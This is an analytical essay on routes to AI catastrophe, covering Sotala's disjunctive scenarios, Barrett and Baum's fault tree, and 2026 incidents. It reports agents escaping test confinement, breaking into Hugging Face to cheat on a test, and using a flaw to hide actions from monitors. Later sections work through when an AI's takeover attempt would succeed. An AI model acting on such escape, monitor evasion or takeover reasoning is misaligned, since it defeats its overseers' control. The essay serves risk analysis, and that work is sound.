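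Researchers might also be so confident in their AI's safety that they see no need to confine it. They may think the system is too weak to be dangerous, which Sotala considered a reasonable view of the AI of 2016, or they may think they have succeeded in giving it human values. This route leads to disaster only if they are mistaken. A mistake about values is harder to discover than one about ability, because researchers can test what a system can do, but an AI planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would hide its true values.

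The last motive is desperation. The economist James Miller pointed out that someone close to death, from illness or because they are losing a war, might release an AI they know to be dangerous. Suppose a dying man believes that his AI has a 5% chance of saving him and a 95% chance of killing everyone. If he cares only about his own survival, it is rational for him to release it, since he will otherwise die, even though everyone else would bear the risk and gain nothing.

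### Advice that people always follow

In the third branch, nobody releases the AI. It only gives advice and people make the decisions, but they lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check what it recommends. Once the AI has been right for long enough, people follow it routinely and find it difficult to question. Sotala's 2018 example is an AI that officially just advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. He also cites a remark by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for the result. Following an AI's recommendations would protect them from blame even better.

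Some of Sotala's examples already existed. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 on weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets and give the operator only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala grants that these machines carry out preset actions and are not autonomous in any strong sense, but the operator hardly has time for a real decision. Other robots locate enemy snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always trust the robot, giving it its own gun would only remove a human approval that was already a formality.

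The chapter adds some cases from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which officials used statistical models to decide which teachers to dismiss and which criminals to sentence more harshly. Some of the people involved doubted the results and could even explain why they were probably wrong, but still deferred to the model unless they had proof. An AI might therefore end up in control without a perfect record, or even people's trust, if anyone who disagrees with it has to prove it wrong.

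An AI in this position is still weaker than one that has escaped, because it can achieve only what people are willing to carry out. An obviously harmful recommendation would give them a reason to stop. To cause a catastrophe, the AI would have to recommend steps that each look reasonable to the people who take them.

### Objections from Sotala's readers

When Sotala presented the first two posts on an online forum, one critic replied that his maps left out every corrective action people might take. The critic compared the maps to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws a punch and then freezes while the teacher shows the correct response.

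The same critic thought that each route was a long conjunction. Large software projects go wrong all the time and need people to repair them. An AGI might crash, end up with inconsistent memories, or freeze while choosing what to do. To escape, the AI would have to avoid all such faults on its first attempt, or its operators would have to repair it and simply turn it back on. The critic thought the first possibility required far too many things to go right, and refused to consider any argument that assumed the second.

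Sotala answered that the normal way to find the right corrective action is to work out what would happen if nobody intervened, and then look for the places where intervention would help most. This is a good defence of the maps as a planning tool but not as a forecast, because a forecast has to include what people would do. Sotala had introduced the series as a reply to people who thought AI risk depended on too many conditions, so the critic had some reason to read it as a claim about how likely disaster is.

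Sotala responded to the point about hidden conjunctions by asking whether the critic was assuming that only one AGI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not end up in control from inside the box. This is a strong reply to the point about software faults, because a fault that ruins a secret escape would not prevent a release, and the owner of a released AI would gladly repair it. But the reply doesn't show that any of the routes is likely. Each still has several steps, and Sotala didn't estimate their probabilities. Barrett and Baum later set out such conditions one by one in a fault tree that includes containment.

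How much corrective action reduces the total risk depends on whether it works against every route. In the earlier example, four independent routes at 10% each gave a total risk of 34%. If people stop nine out of ten disasters on every route before they happen, each route's chance falls to 1% and the total to about 4%. If they stop nine out of ten escapes but can do nothing about the other three routes, the total is still about 28%.

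Another commenter thought the maps were too narrow, because AI could cause human extinction without being generally intelligent, improving itself or controlling anything. For example, a program that helps a terrorist design a virus has no goals of its own and can stay on one computer. Sotala called this an excellent point and said he planned to write about such cases. They are also a serious problem for confinement, because the program does its damage by giving a useful answer to the wrong person.

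This commenter also argued that a method for making AI safe is of little use until developers worldwide adopt it. Computer viruses still spread, although experts know a lot about stopping them, because many people work to get around the defences. When a third reader asked for a similar map of the ways AI could go well, Sotala suggested that his survey with Yampolskiy might count as one, if each proposal in it was a separate way to succeed. That is optimistic, since a proposal can work as intended and still leave some routes to disaster open.

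More fundamentally, the critic rejected the idea of a consistent human morality and asked what "AI risk" could mean without one. Sotala admitted that he had no exact definition, only a sense that some futures would be horrifying and others fantastic. His later threshold of ten million deaths avoids much of this difficulty, since people who disagree about morality can still agree on a number of deaths.

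### Delegation in 2026

Profit and competition are the motives on Sotala's list with the clearest evidence ten years later. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development it hands over to its AI, Claude. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, which needs no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

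Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL4 is close to what the US military meant by "on the loop".

About 30,000 agents, or AIs that carry out tasks by themselves, were working on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any one time in August. At this scale, software does most of the supervision. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's billion or more decisions, or at least 21,000. A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 50 of the most important of these cases go to a human, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions.

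The figures don't show whether 50 cases a week is enough. The agents may rarely do anything that needs a person's attention, or the monitors may be missing things. In either case, Anthropic's staff depend heavily on automated systems to flag worrying actions, which somewhat resembles Sotala's third branch. Anthropic compiled the figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and an AI laboratory probably delegates more to AI than most businesses do.

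As AI improves, people also lose more by supervising it closely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A manager who checked every step of such a task would lose much of the benefit of delegating it.

### Unauthorised action and the pauses of 2026

Evidence for the escape branch comes from the companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised action during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do, so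 people had already loosened the agents' confinement before they escaped. According to OpenAI, the agents escaped mainly because they were trying to cheat on a very difficult test, which is very different from planning to take over the world.

METR had earlier documented 44 other incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such incidents show that AIs do sometimes act outside the limits people set for them, which is one step in a route to catastrophe. None was a catastrophe, and none shows that the remaining steps would follow.

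The July incident is also a good test of the critic's objections from 2016. As the critic would have expected, ordinary software trouble gave the agents away at first, when their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation the next day. But the team then fixed the problems it knew about and let the tests resume, a possibility the critic had refused to consider. Within days the agents were again doing what the repairs should have prevented.

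An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people handling the July outage didn't realise how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI discovered the wider activity on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and then began shutting down the tests.

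Whether OpenAI had lost control in the meantime depends on the definition. A United Nations scientific panel defines this as a situation where humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, so its main failure was not noticing sooner. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, counts the incident as a significant loss of control because the agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

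The companies then took the kind of corrective action that Sotala's maps leave out. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions.

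OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and in some cases they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

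In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

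The pauses support the critic's view that people would respond, and they happened without a catastrophe. But the response was limited, because OpenAI acted after its agents had already reached other organisations, and it decided for itself when to start again.

Repairs at one company also don't protect anyone from another company's AI, which is why the 2016 commenter worried about getting safety methods adopted everywhere. In October 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave a group of agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the agents tried to break into the website of Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI has not independently confirmed this. The first incident was on 20 October, and Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

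A longer pause would be harder for any company to accept. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the text of a July 2026 statement saying that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down despite this pressure, but one of OpenAI's pauses lasted only two weeks and the other only 11 days. It is much less clear that a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

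## A fault tree for superintelligence catastrophe (Barrett and Baum, 2017)

Sotala's critic had complained that each route to disaster depended on a long list of unstated conditions. Barrett and Baum, two analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote out such a list for the classic takeover story in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). They arranged the published arguments in a diagram called ASI-PATH, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The diagram links events with both "and" and "or", and how much the alternative routes matter depends on where each one appears.

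### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Logic gates show how the causes of each event combine, with an AND gate requiring all of them to occur and an OR gate at least one. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of catastrophic failure in nuclear reactors. Before their 2017 paper, Barrett and Baum had used fault trees to study how the United States and Russia might inadvertently start a nuclear war.

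Suppose a hospital loses power only if the grid fails AND its backup generator fails. The generator fails if it has no fuel OR if its starter motor is broken. The hospital can lose power in two ways: the grid fails and the generator has no fuel, or the grid fails and the starter motor is broken. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event (here, the power loss). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which dangers from AI to analyse and reduce first.

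If the grid has a 10% chance of failing, and each of the two generator faults independently has a 20% chance of being present, the generator has a 36% chance of failing and the hospital has a 3.6% chance of losing power. Even with a hundred possible faults in the generator, the chance of losing power could not exceed 10%, because the hospital needs the generator only when the grid is down.

An influence diagram shows how decisions and events change the probability of other events. An arrow from "inspect the generator monthly" to "no fuel" means that inspections affect how often the tank is empty. Barrett and Baum added five such decisions to their fault tree:

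- setting up boards to review risky research;
- encouraging research on safety;
- enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up with AI;
- confining the AI;
- using some AIs to restrain others.

### Six conditions that must all hold

The top event in ASI-PATH is a superintelligence causing a major global catastrophe. An AND gate below it joins two halves of the story. In one half, an AI takes off and gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the world. In the other, it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Each half needs three conditions, so all six must hold:

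1. **Superintelligence is possible.** An AI that improves itself can become superintelligent. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues had argued that it is far from certain humans could build even a human-level AI, or that such an AI could improve itself this far.
2. **Someone builds a seed AI.** This is an AI capable of starting the process.
3. **Containment fails.** Nothing stops the process from producing a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage.
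4. **Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.**
5. **The AI does not make its own goals safe.** Some writers thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become altruistic and cooperative. Steve Omohundro argued that even the goal of playing good chess could be dangerous, because an AI might take the world's resources to play better.
6. **Nothing deters the AI.** Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage.

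Each condition's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. For example, nobody can build an AI capable of becoming superintelligent, the second condition, unless superintelligence is possible, the first. A sceptic who lowers both estimates because they doubt that superintelligence is possible counts that doubt twice.

Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of the world to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. If it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

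### The alternatives lower down

Three of the six conditions can come about in several ways. The tree gives seven ways to build a seed AI:

- an AGI that emerges from a network of AIs, for example if the internet "wakes up";
- any other AGI;
- an AI that is worse than people at most things but has a special talent for programming and AI research;
- an AI based partly on the human brain;
- some other new design;
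- an emulation of a whole human brain;
- some other kind of seed AI.

Any one of these is enough, but brain emulation itself requires three steps, joined in the tree by an AND gate. Researchers would have to scan a brain in sufficient detail, turn the scan into a digital representation of its network of neurons, and run it as a working simulation. Emulation would take less theoretical insight than a new design but more advanced technology.

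Containment consists of limits on takeoff and measures to hold a superintelligence that already exists. Takeoff limits can fail in six ways. Three are hard takeoffs from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey: hardware overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion. The other three are gradual versions of the same processes, in which an AI slowly acquires more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum note that acquiring more hardware might instead lead to a hard takeoff, because an AI that could get more computers than its designers intended might be able to take most of the world's computers at once.

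Containment of a superintelligence can fail because its makers never use containment measures or because the AI escapes. In the first case, the makers might lack the means, expect the measures not to work, or want the AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Most of Sotala's motives for releasing an AI would fit in the first case.

The last group of alternatives concerns human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof of safety before anyone started the AI. Others, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, preferred to guide it during a soft takeoff with rewards and punishments, somewhat as parents guide a child. A third category covers every other approach. ASI-PATH lists five ways in which each approach can fail:

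- **No attempt.** The developers don't try it.
- **Theory failure.** They choose a goal that turns out to be dangerous.
- **Implementation failure.** A programming error or hardware fault spoils a sound plan.
- **Adversary failure.** A rogue employee, a rival team or another AI interferes.
- **Other failure.**

Each can happen before or during takeoff, so an approach can fail in ten ways. If each way had an independent 10% chance of happening, the approach would fail with a probability of about 65%, even though each failure is unlikely. But only one approach has to succeed for the goals to be safe. If the three approaches fail independently, the probability that all three fail is about 28%.

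### The gate under "containment fails"

Barrett and Baum first describe an OR gate, writing that "containment fails if takeoff limits fail or if superintelligence containment fails." Their next sentence describes an AND gate, in which a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage if an AI takes off "and if the resulting ASI is not contained." Their 2016 preprint contains the same two sentences.

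Barrett and Baum's definition of containment covers any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and only the AND gate fits it. If the takeoff limits work, no superintelligence exists. If they fail but the superintelligence stays securely confined, it has no decisive strategic advantage. An OR gate would count that case as a containment failure even though the AI is still contained.

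If each part has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment has a 25% chance of failing under an AND gate and a 75% chance under an OR gate. The two gates are easy to confuse because people think about safety in terms of success, while a fault tree describes failure. Containment succeeds if either the takeoff limits or the later measures work, so it fails only if both fail.

### Gates that could be either

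Barrett and Baum also drew a second version of the goal-safety branch that lists specific measures instead of general kinds of failure. Developers could build four kinds of measure into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable through self-improvement, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else that helps. They could also take further measures during takeoff. Because nobody knew which combination would be enough, Barrett and Baum labeled two gates in the diagram "AND/OR?".

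One of these gates joins the four built-in measures. If any one measure is enough on its own, the protection fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be an AND gate. For example, an AI that stays open to training might not need safe goals at the start, because people could correct them later. But if the measures depend on each other, the protection fails when any one of them fails, so the gate should be an OR gate. For instance, safe goals may be useless if they change as the AI improves itself.

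The other gate combines the built-in measures with the measures taken during takeoff. In a hard takeoff, people have no time to intervene, so safety may depend entirely on what they built in beforehand. In a soft takeoff, they might need both kinds of measures, since an AI can learn safe goals only if its makers left it open to learning them.

Suppose that each built-in measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, and so do the measures during takeoff taken as a whole. The probability that the goals end up unsafe then depends almost entirely on the gates:

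| Gate joining the four built-in measures | Gate joining the two stages | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3% |
| OR | AND | 47% |
| AND | OR | 53% |
| OR | OR | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. If all four are equally likely, the average is 50%. That figure accurately summarizes ignorance about the gates, but depending on which combination is correct, the same individual measures could make the goals almost certainly safe or leave them almost certainly unsafe. Experts who agreed on how reliable each measure was could therefore still disagree sharply about the risk. Barrett and Baum name the combination of measures needed for safe goals as one of the main uncertainties in the subject.

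### Why more routes may add little

ASI-PATH has 84 routes to a decisive strategic advantage alone, combining seven kinds of seed AI, six takeoffs and two ways for a superintelligence to end up uncontained. All 84 lead to the same top event and need the same other conditions, so they are weaker support for the disjunctive argument than they may appear.

Suppose each of the six top conditions has an independent probability of 50%. The probability of the catastrophe is then

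0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose that each of the seven ways to build a seed AI has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then more than 99%. But the total risk only doubles, to about 3.1%, because the other five conditions are no more likely than before. Adding seven more ways to build a seed AI would barely increase the total risk.

Alternatives matter more if they affect several conditions. If many routes made the seed AI, the failure of containment and the failure of human safety efforts all certain, the three remaining conditions, at 50% each, would put the probability of disaster at 12.5%, which is eight times the original figure but still far from certain.

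In a conjunctive model like this one, the total probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition at the top of the tree. If there is only a 5% chance that nothing deters a superintelligence, the risk in this model is at most 5%, however many seed AIs or takeoffs there are. Six equally likely, independent conditions would each need a probability of about 89% for the total to reach 50%.

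The tree also shows that Sotala's claim that people have to deal with every pathway applies only to alternatives below an OR gate. If there are seven ways to build a seed AI, each with a 50% chance, blocking one still leaves the probability of a seed AI above 98%. But this catastrophe requires all six conditions at the top of the tree, so reliably preventing any one of them is enough to prevent it. The best place to intervene may therefore be a condition with few alternatives below it, if people can influence it.

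### Bostrom and Goertzel in numbers

Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities in their first paper because they thought many of the values were highly uncertain and would require much more research to estimate properly. Later that year, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the six conditions to compare the views of Bostrom and Goertzel in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. Both men were concerned about the effects of superintelligence on society, but they disagreed on three points that correspond to conditions in the tree.

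The first disagreement affects containment. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI that can hide its real values. Goertzel thought an AI of intermediate intelligence would be a poor liar, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated." It would probably do something objectionable before it learned what to hide and how. People could then reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues call this alternative the "sordid stumble".

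Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would want. Bostrom argued that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel used an argument from Sotala, who thought human values might be harder to learn than most concepts but pointed out that AI was getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that almost all humans have broadly acceptable values, but almost none could take over the world. An AI may therefore acquire good values more easily than the ability to take over the world, although they concede that its mind could be very different from a human's.

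The third disagreement is about whether an AI might improve its own values. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its existing goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Goertzel thought nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. Such convergence would make a good outcome more likely for an AI that started with bad values, but would not guarantee one. Goertzel acknowledged that universal values could be abstract enough to permit things people today would find abhorrent. Convergence could also change the values of an AI that started with good ones.

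Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then decided how much weight to give Bostrom's view, with the rest going to Goertzel's:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 91% |

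Multiplying the three numbers in each column gives a risk of about 51% for Bostrom's position, 10% for Goertzel's and 25% for the weighted average. Giving the two men equal weight on every point results in 26%.

None of these numbers came from Bostrom or Goertzel. Baum and colleagues chose them "with little effort" to illustrate the method, and they set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience. They thought that superintelligence was probably possible and that deterrence was unlikely to work, but they were much less sure that anyone would build a seed AI. If the chance of that were 20%, the range would fall from 10–51% to 2–10%, but the fivefold difference between Bostrom and Goertzel would remain.

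Most of that difference comes from the two questions about values. Bostrom's estimate is 2.25 times Goertzel's for human attempts to make the goals safe and 1.9 times for the AI's own attempts, but only 1.2 times for containment. Baum and colleagues deliberately made the gap for containment small because containment also depends on factors such as the speed of takeoff.

This makes their weakest judgment less important. They gave the sordid stumble a weight of 90%, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from able to deceive people with a web of lies. That is poor evidence about more capable systems, but reversing the weights on this point would raise the total only from 25% to 29%.

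The Hugging Face incident of 2026 partly fits Goertzel's view, since OpenAI's agents gave themselves away early. But OpenAI missed the significance of the signs, and Baum and colleagues had warned that detection depends on human effort as well as the AI's skill at deception.

Averaging each condition separately also assumes that a man who is right about one condition is no more likely to be right about the others. If instead one of them is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that one, the risk is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%, compared with 26% when each condition is averaged first. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, Barrett and Baum (2017) warn that averaging can hide differences in experts' basic assumptions and that it is sometimes better to keep their estimates separate. The full range of 10% to 51% is therefore more informative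 than the 25% in the middle, though Baum and colleagues add that both men could be wrong and that other plausible views could lead to almost any figure.

### When confinement could backfire

Baum and colleagues then used the model to examine how strictly developers should confine an AI. Strict confinement makes it harder for the AI to gain power, so containment is less likely to fail. But it could also worsen another condition in the model by limiting the AI's contact with people, and therefore its chances of learning their values.

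Bostrom had proposed a single international project whose scientists would live in physical isolation and communicate with the outside world through one carefully checked channel. Goertzel thought an open project would be safer, because an AI that dealt with many people and other AIs would be less likely to develop in an unwanted direction.

Baum and colleagues conclude that the best level of confinement depends on the balance between these two effects, which they didn't try to measure. But their numbers help explain the dispute. On Bostrom's figures, human attempts to make the goals safe already fail 90% of the time, so confinement can't make that much worse. Even if it made those attempts certain to fail, it would reduce the total risk if it cut the chance of a containment failure from 60% to below 54%. On Goertzel's figures, the attempts fail only 40% of the time, so confinement could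 make them much less reliable. If it made them certain to fail, it would have to cut the chance of a containment failure from 50% to below 20% to reduce the total risk.

Baum and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the confinement for the AI to learn from. If this worked nearly as well as contact with people, strict confinement would have few disadvantages. That depends on whether an AI can learn to share human values from a record of them, rather than only to describe them.

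### What the tree leaves out

ASI-PATH covers only catastrophes in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage. It leaves out a terrorist who uses an ordinary AI to design a virus, and a society that gradually hands its affairs to many AIs, none of which is superintelligent. The model's soft takeoffs are slower forms of self-improvement, not the gradual replacement of human workers that Sotala describes. A simpler tree in Barrett and Baum's companion chapter adds one alternative, in which people build a superintelligence directly, without the AI improving itself, but the tree still requires the AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

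Fault trees also work best when engineers can identify the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that this is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for many purposes in open-ended environments. ASI-PATH partly addresses this by including "other" among the kinds of seed AI, the approaches to safety and the ways they can fail. These entries show that the lists are incomplete, but they are very hard to quantify. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on whether fault trees, influence diagrams or some other method is best for a given AI risk.

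Another difficulty is that one cause can affect several conditions. In ASI-PATH, review boards influence both whether anyone builds a seed AI and whether its makers use containment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that effective boards exist, and that each of two conditions has a probability of 20% with them and 80% without them. Each condition then has an overall probability of 50%, and treating them as independent gives a 25% chance that both hold. The correct figure is 34%, because the lack of effective boards makes both conditions more likely. Six conditions form 15 pairs that could be related in this way. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

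Detailed models of this kind of catastrophe are still uncommon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to focus less on concrete scenarios and risk models. Its example is a single line in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct.

A tree that included other kinds of catastrophe would need an OR gate above the six conditions rather than below them. The takeover would then be one branch among several, and an unlikely condition in it would limit only that branch's risk. If the takeover has a 1.6% probability, adding an independent catastrophe with a 10% probability raises the total to about 11%, whereas making the seed AI certain instead raises it only to 3.1%.

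## Combining the routes: Sotala's 2018 chapter

Sotala (2019) brings together the routes from his posts, adds some new ones and examines how they combine in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the longest of his pieces. His approach does roughly what an OR gate above Barrett and Baum's six conditions would do. The chapter is usually cited as 2019, but it came out in August 2018 in Yampolskiy's anthology *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018).

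### A lower bar than world domination

Barrett and Baum's tree requires the AI to have a decisive strategic advantage, which Sotala considers too strict. He imagines an AI that destroys both humanity and itself in an attack. The AI never dominates the world, so it has no decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, but the result is still a catastrophe.

Sotala therefore introduced the major strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". His threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths, about 0.12% of the people now alive. Both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed more people than that, so an AI with a major strategic advantage might do no more harm than humanity has survived before.

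Lowering the threshold can't make the risk smaller, because human extinction would also involve more than ten million deaths. How much larger it makes the risk depends on how likely AIs are to cause disasters that kill more than ten million people but not everyone. The lower threshold also gives no new reason to expect extinction. A critic can accept a scenario in which AI kills twenty million people and still think it won't end humanity.

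Sotala does link the two. A lesser catastrophe could contribute to "global turbulence", when events challenge existing institutions and make it harder to coordinate and plan ahead. Another AI project that got out of control during the turbulence might do even more damage.

To see how much this link could matter, suppose there is a 2% chance that AI causes extinction and no chance of a lesser AI catastrophe. Now add a 20% chance of a lesser catastrophe, which would double the chance of extinction afterwards. The total chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 2% to about 22%, but the chance of extinction rises only to 2.4%.

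A lesser catastrophe could also make extinction less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after incidents far short of a catastrophe, and governments would probably react much more strongly to millions of deaths. If the lesser catastrophe halved the later chance of extinction, the overall chance would fall to 1.8%. The chapter therefore makes a stronger case that AI could kill a great many people than that it could kill everyone.

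*Book review AI safety and security*, which covers the whole anthology, describes this as the chapter's main improvement on ASI-PATH, which omits major strategic advantages and turbulence. That is accurate, though Barrett and Baum did not set out to cover them.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala reduces the argument in Bostrom's book to two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over the world. The second step works because a superintelligence has, by assumption, every mental ability that a takeover requires. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities. An AI that had them would be just as dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else.

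He concentrates on three that could do major damage:

- biological warfare;
- cyberwarfare;
- social manipulation, which means getting people to do what the AI wants.

He doesn't claim that the list is complete, and his summary of the chapter adds an entry for "something else".

Some critics say that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because intelligence isn't a single quantity that an AI could have more of. Sotala answers that an AI doesn't have to be superhuman in every kind of intelligence, "just the ones we care about". This reply is more convincing for a catastrophe than for a takeover. To rule the world, an AI would have to defeat or win over armies, keep supplies moving and hold on to power afterwards, so the list of crucial capabilities might be almost as long as the list of human abilities. Killing ten million people could require far fewer capabilities.

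How capable an AI has to be also depends on its surroundings. Sotala notes that how much skill in biological warfare would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. He adds that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. The danger there comes from the person's position, and an AI in the same position wouldn't need any special ability either.

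### When an AI stops cooperating

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI acts against humans once it has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could eventually gain such an advantage seems to have no reason to act sooner.

Sotala argued that competition between AIs could give one of them a reason to act before it is fully prepared. Suppose two AGIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

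Some made-up numbers show how this works. An AI would have a 2% chance of success if it attempted a takeover today. After a year of preparation the chance would be 10%, after two years 40% and after three years 80%. Each rival independently has a 30% chance per year of succeeding first, which would leave this AI with no chance at all. Its overall chance is the probability that no rival has succeeded yet, multiplied by the probability that its own attempt works:

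| Number of rivals | Act now | Wait one year | Wait two years | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| One | 2% | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| Three | 2% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Ten | 2% | 0.3% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Of these four options, an AI with no rivals or only one does best to wait three years. With three rivals, it should act after two years, when its attempt is still more likely to fail than succeed. With ten, it should act immediately, although it would fail 49 times out of 50. In general, waiting helps only while the chance that the AI's attempt would succeed grows proportionally faster than its chance of still being in the race shrinks.

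The bottom row assumes that the rivals are strong. If they are no better prepared than this AI, and all ten make early attempts with a 2% chance of success each, the probability that any of them succeeds is only about 18%. An AI that let them go first and prepared for a year would then have an overall chance of about 8%, compared with 2% if it had also acted early. An early attempt therefore makes sense only if the rivals are well ahead or if their failures would also ruin this AI's prospects. The second condition is quite plausible, since people who had just stopped ten hostile AIs would probably shut down anything similar.

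An AI that turns on its makers also may not want to rule the world. Sotala suggests it might only want to reach a position where it can act more freely and resist takeovers by stronger AIs. This is easier than taking over the world, so the AI could try it sooner. OpenAI's agents had an even more modest aim when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026, mainly to cheat on a test.

The AI's decision also depends on what it would give up. If it can get 30% of what it wants by working with people, it has little reason to gamble that on a 2% chance of getting everything. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next week has much less to lose. Sotala gives the range of thresholds as "very low to very high, depending on various factors" and doesn't pick a typical one.

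All of this assumes the AI can estimate its chances and act on the estimate. A weak AI might badly overrate itself and act even earlier than it should, or fail to notice a good opportunity.

An AI that acts early, at a low threshold, is weaker and easier to defeat, so it is less likely to end humanity. But if many AIs have low thresholds, people may have to deal with many attempts, and a failed takeover can still kill millions.

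### Five dimensions and four scenarios

In his post of April 2016, Sotala had listed four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. His table for the chapter has five dimensions, and the sources of capability are only one of them:

- **Level of advantage.** Decisive or major.
- **Threshold for non-cooperation.** Anywhere from very low to very high.
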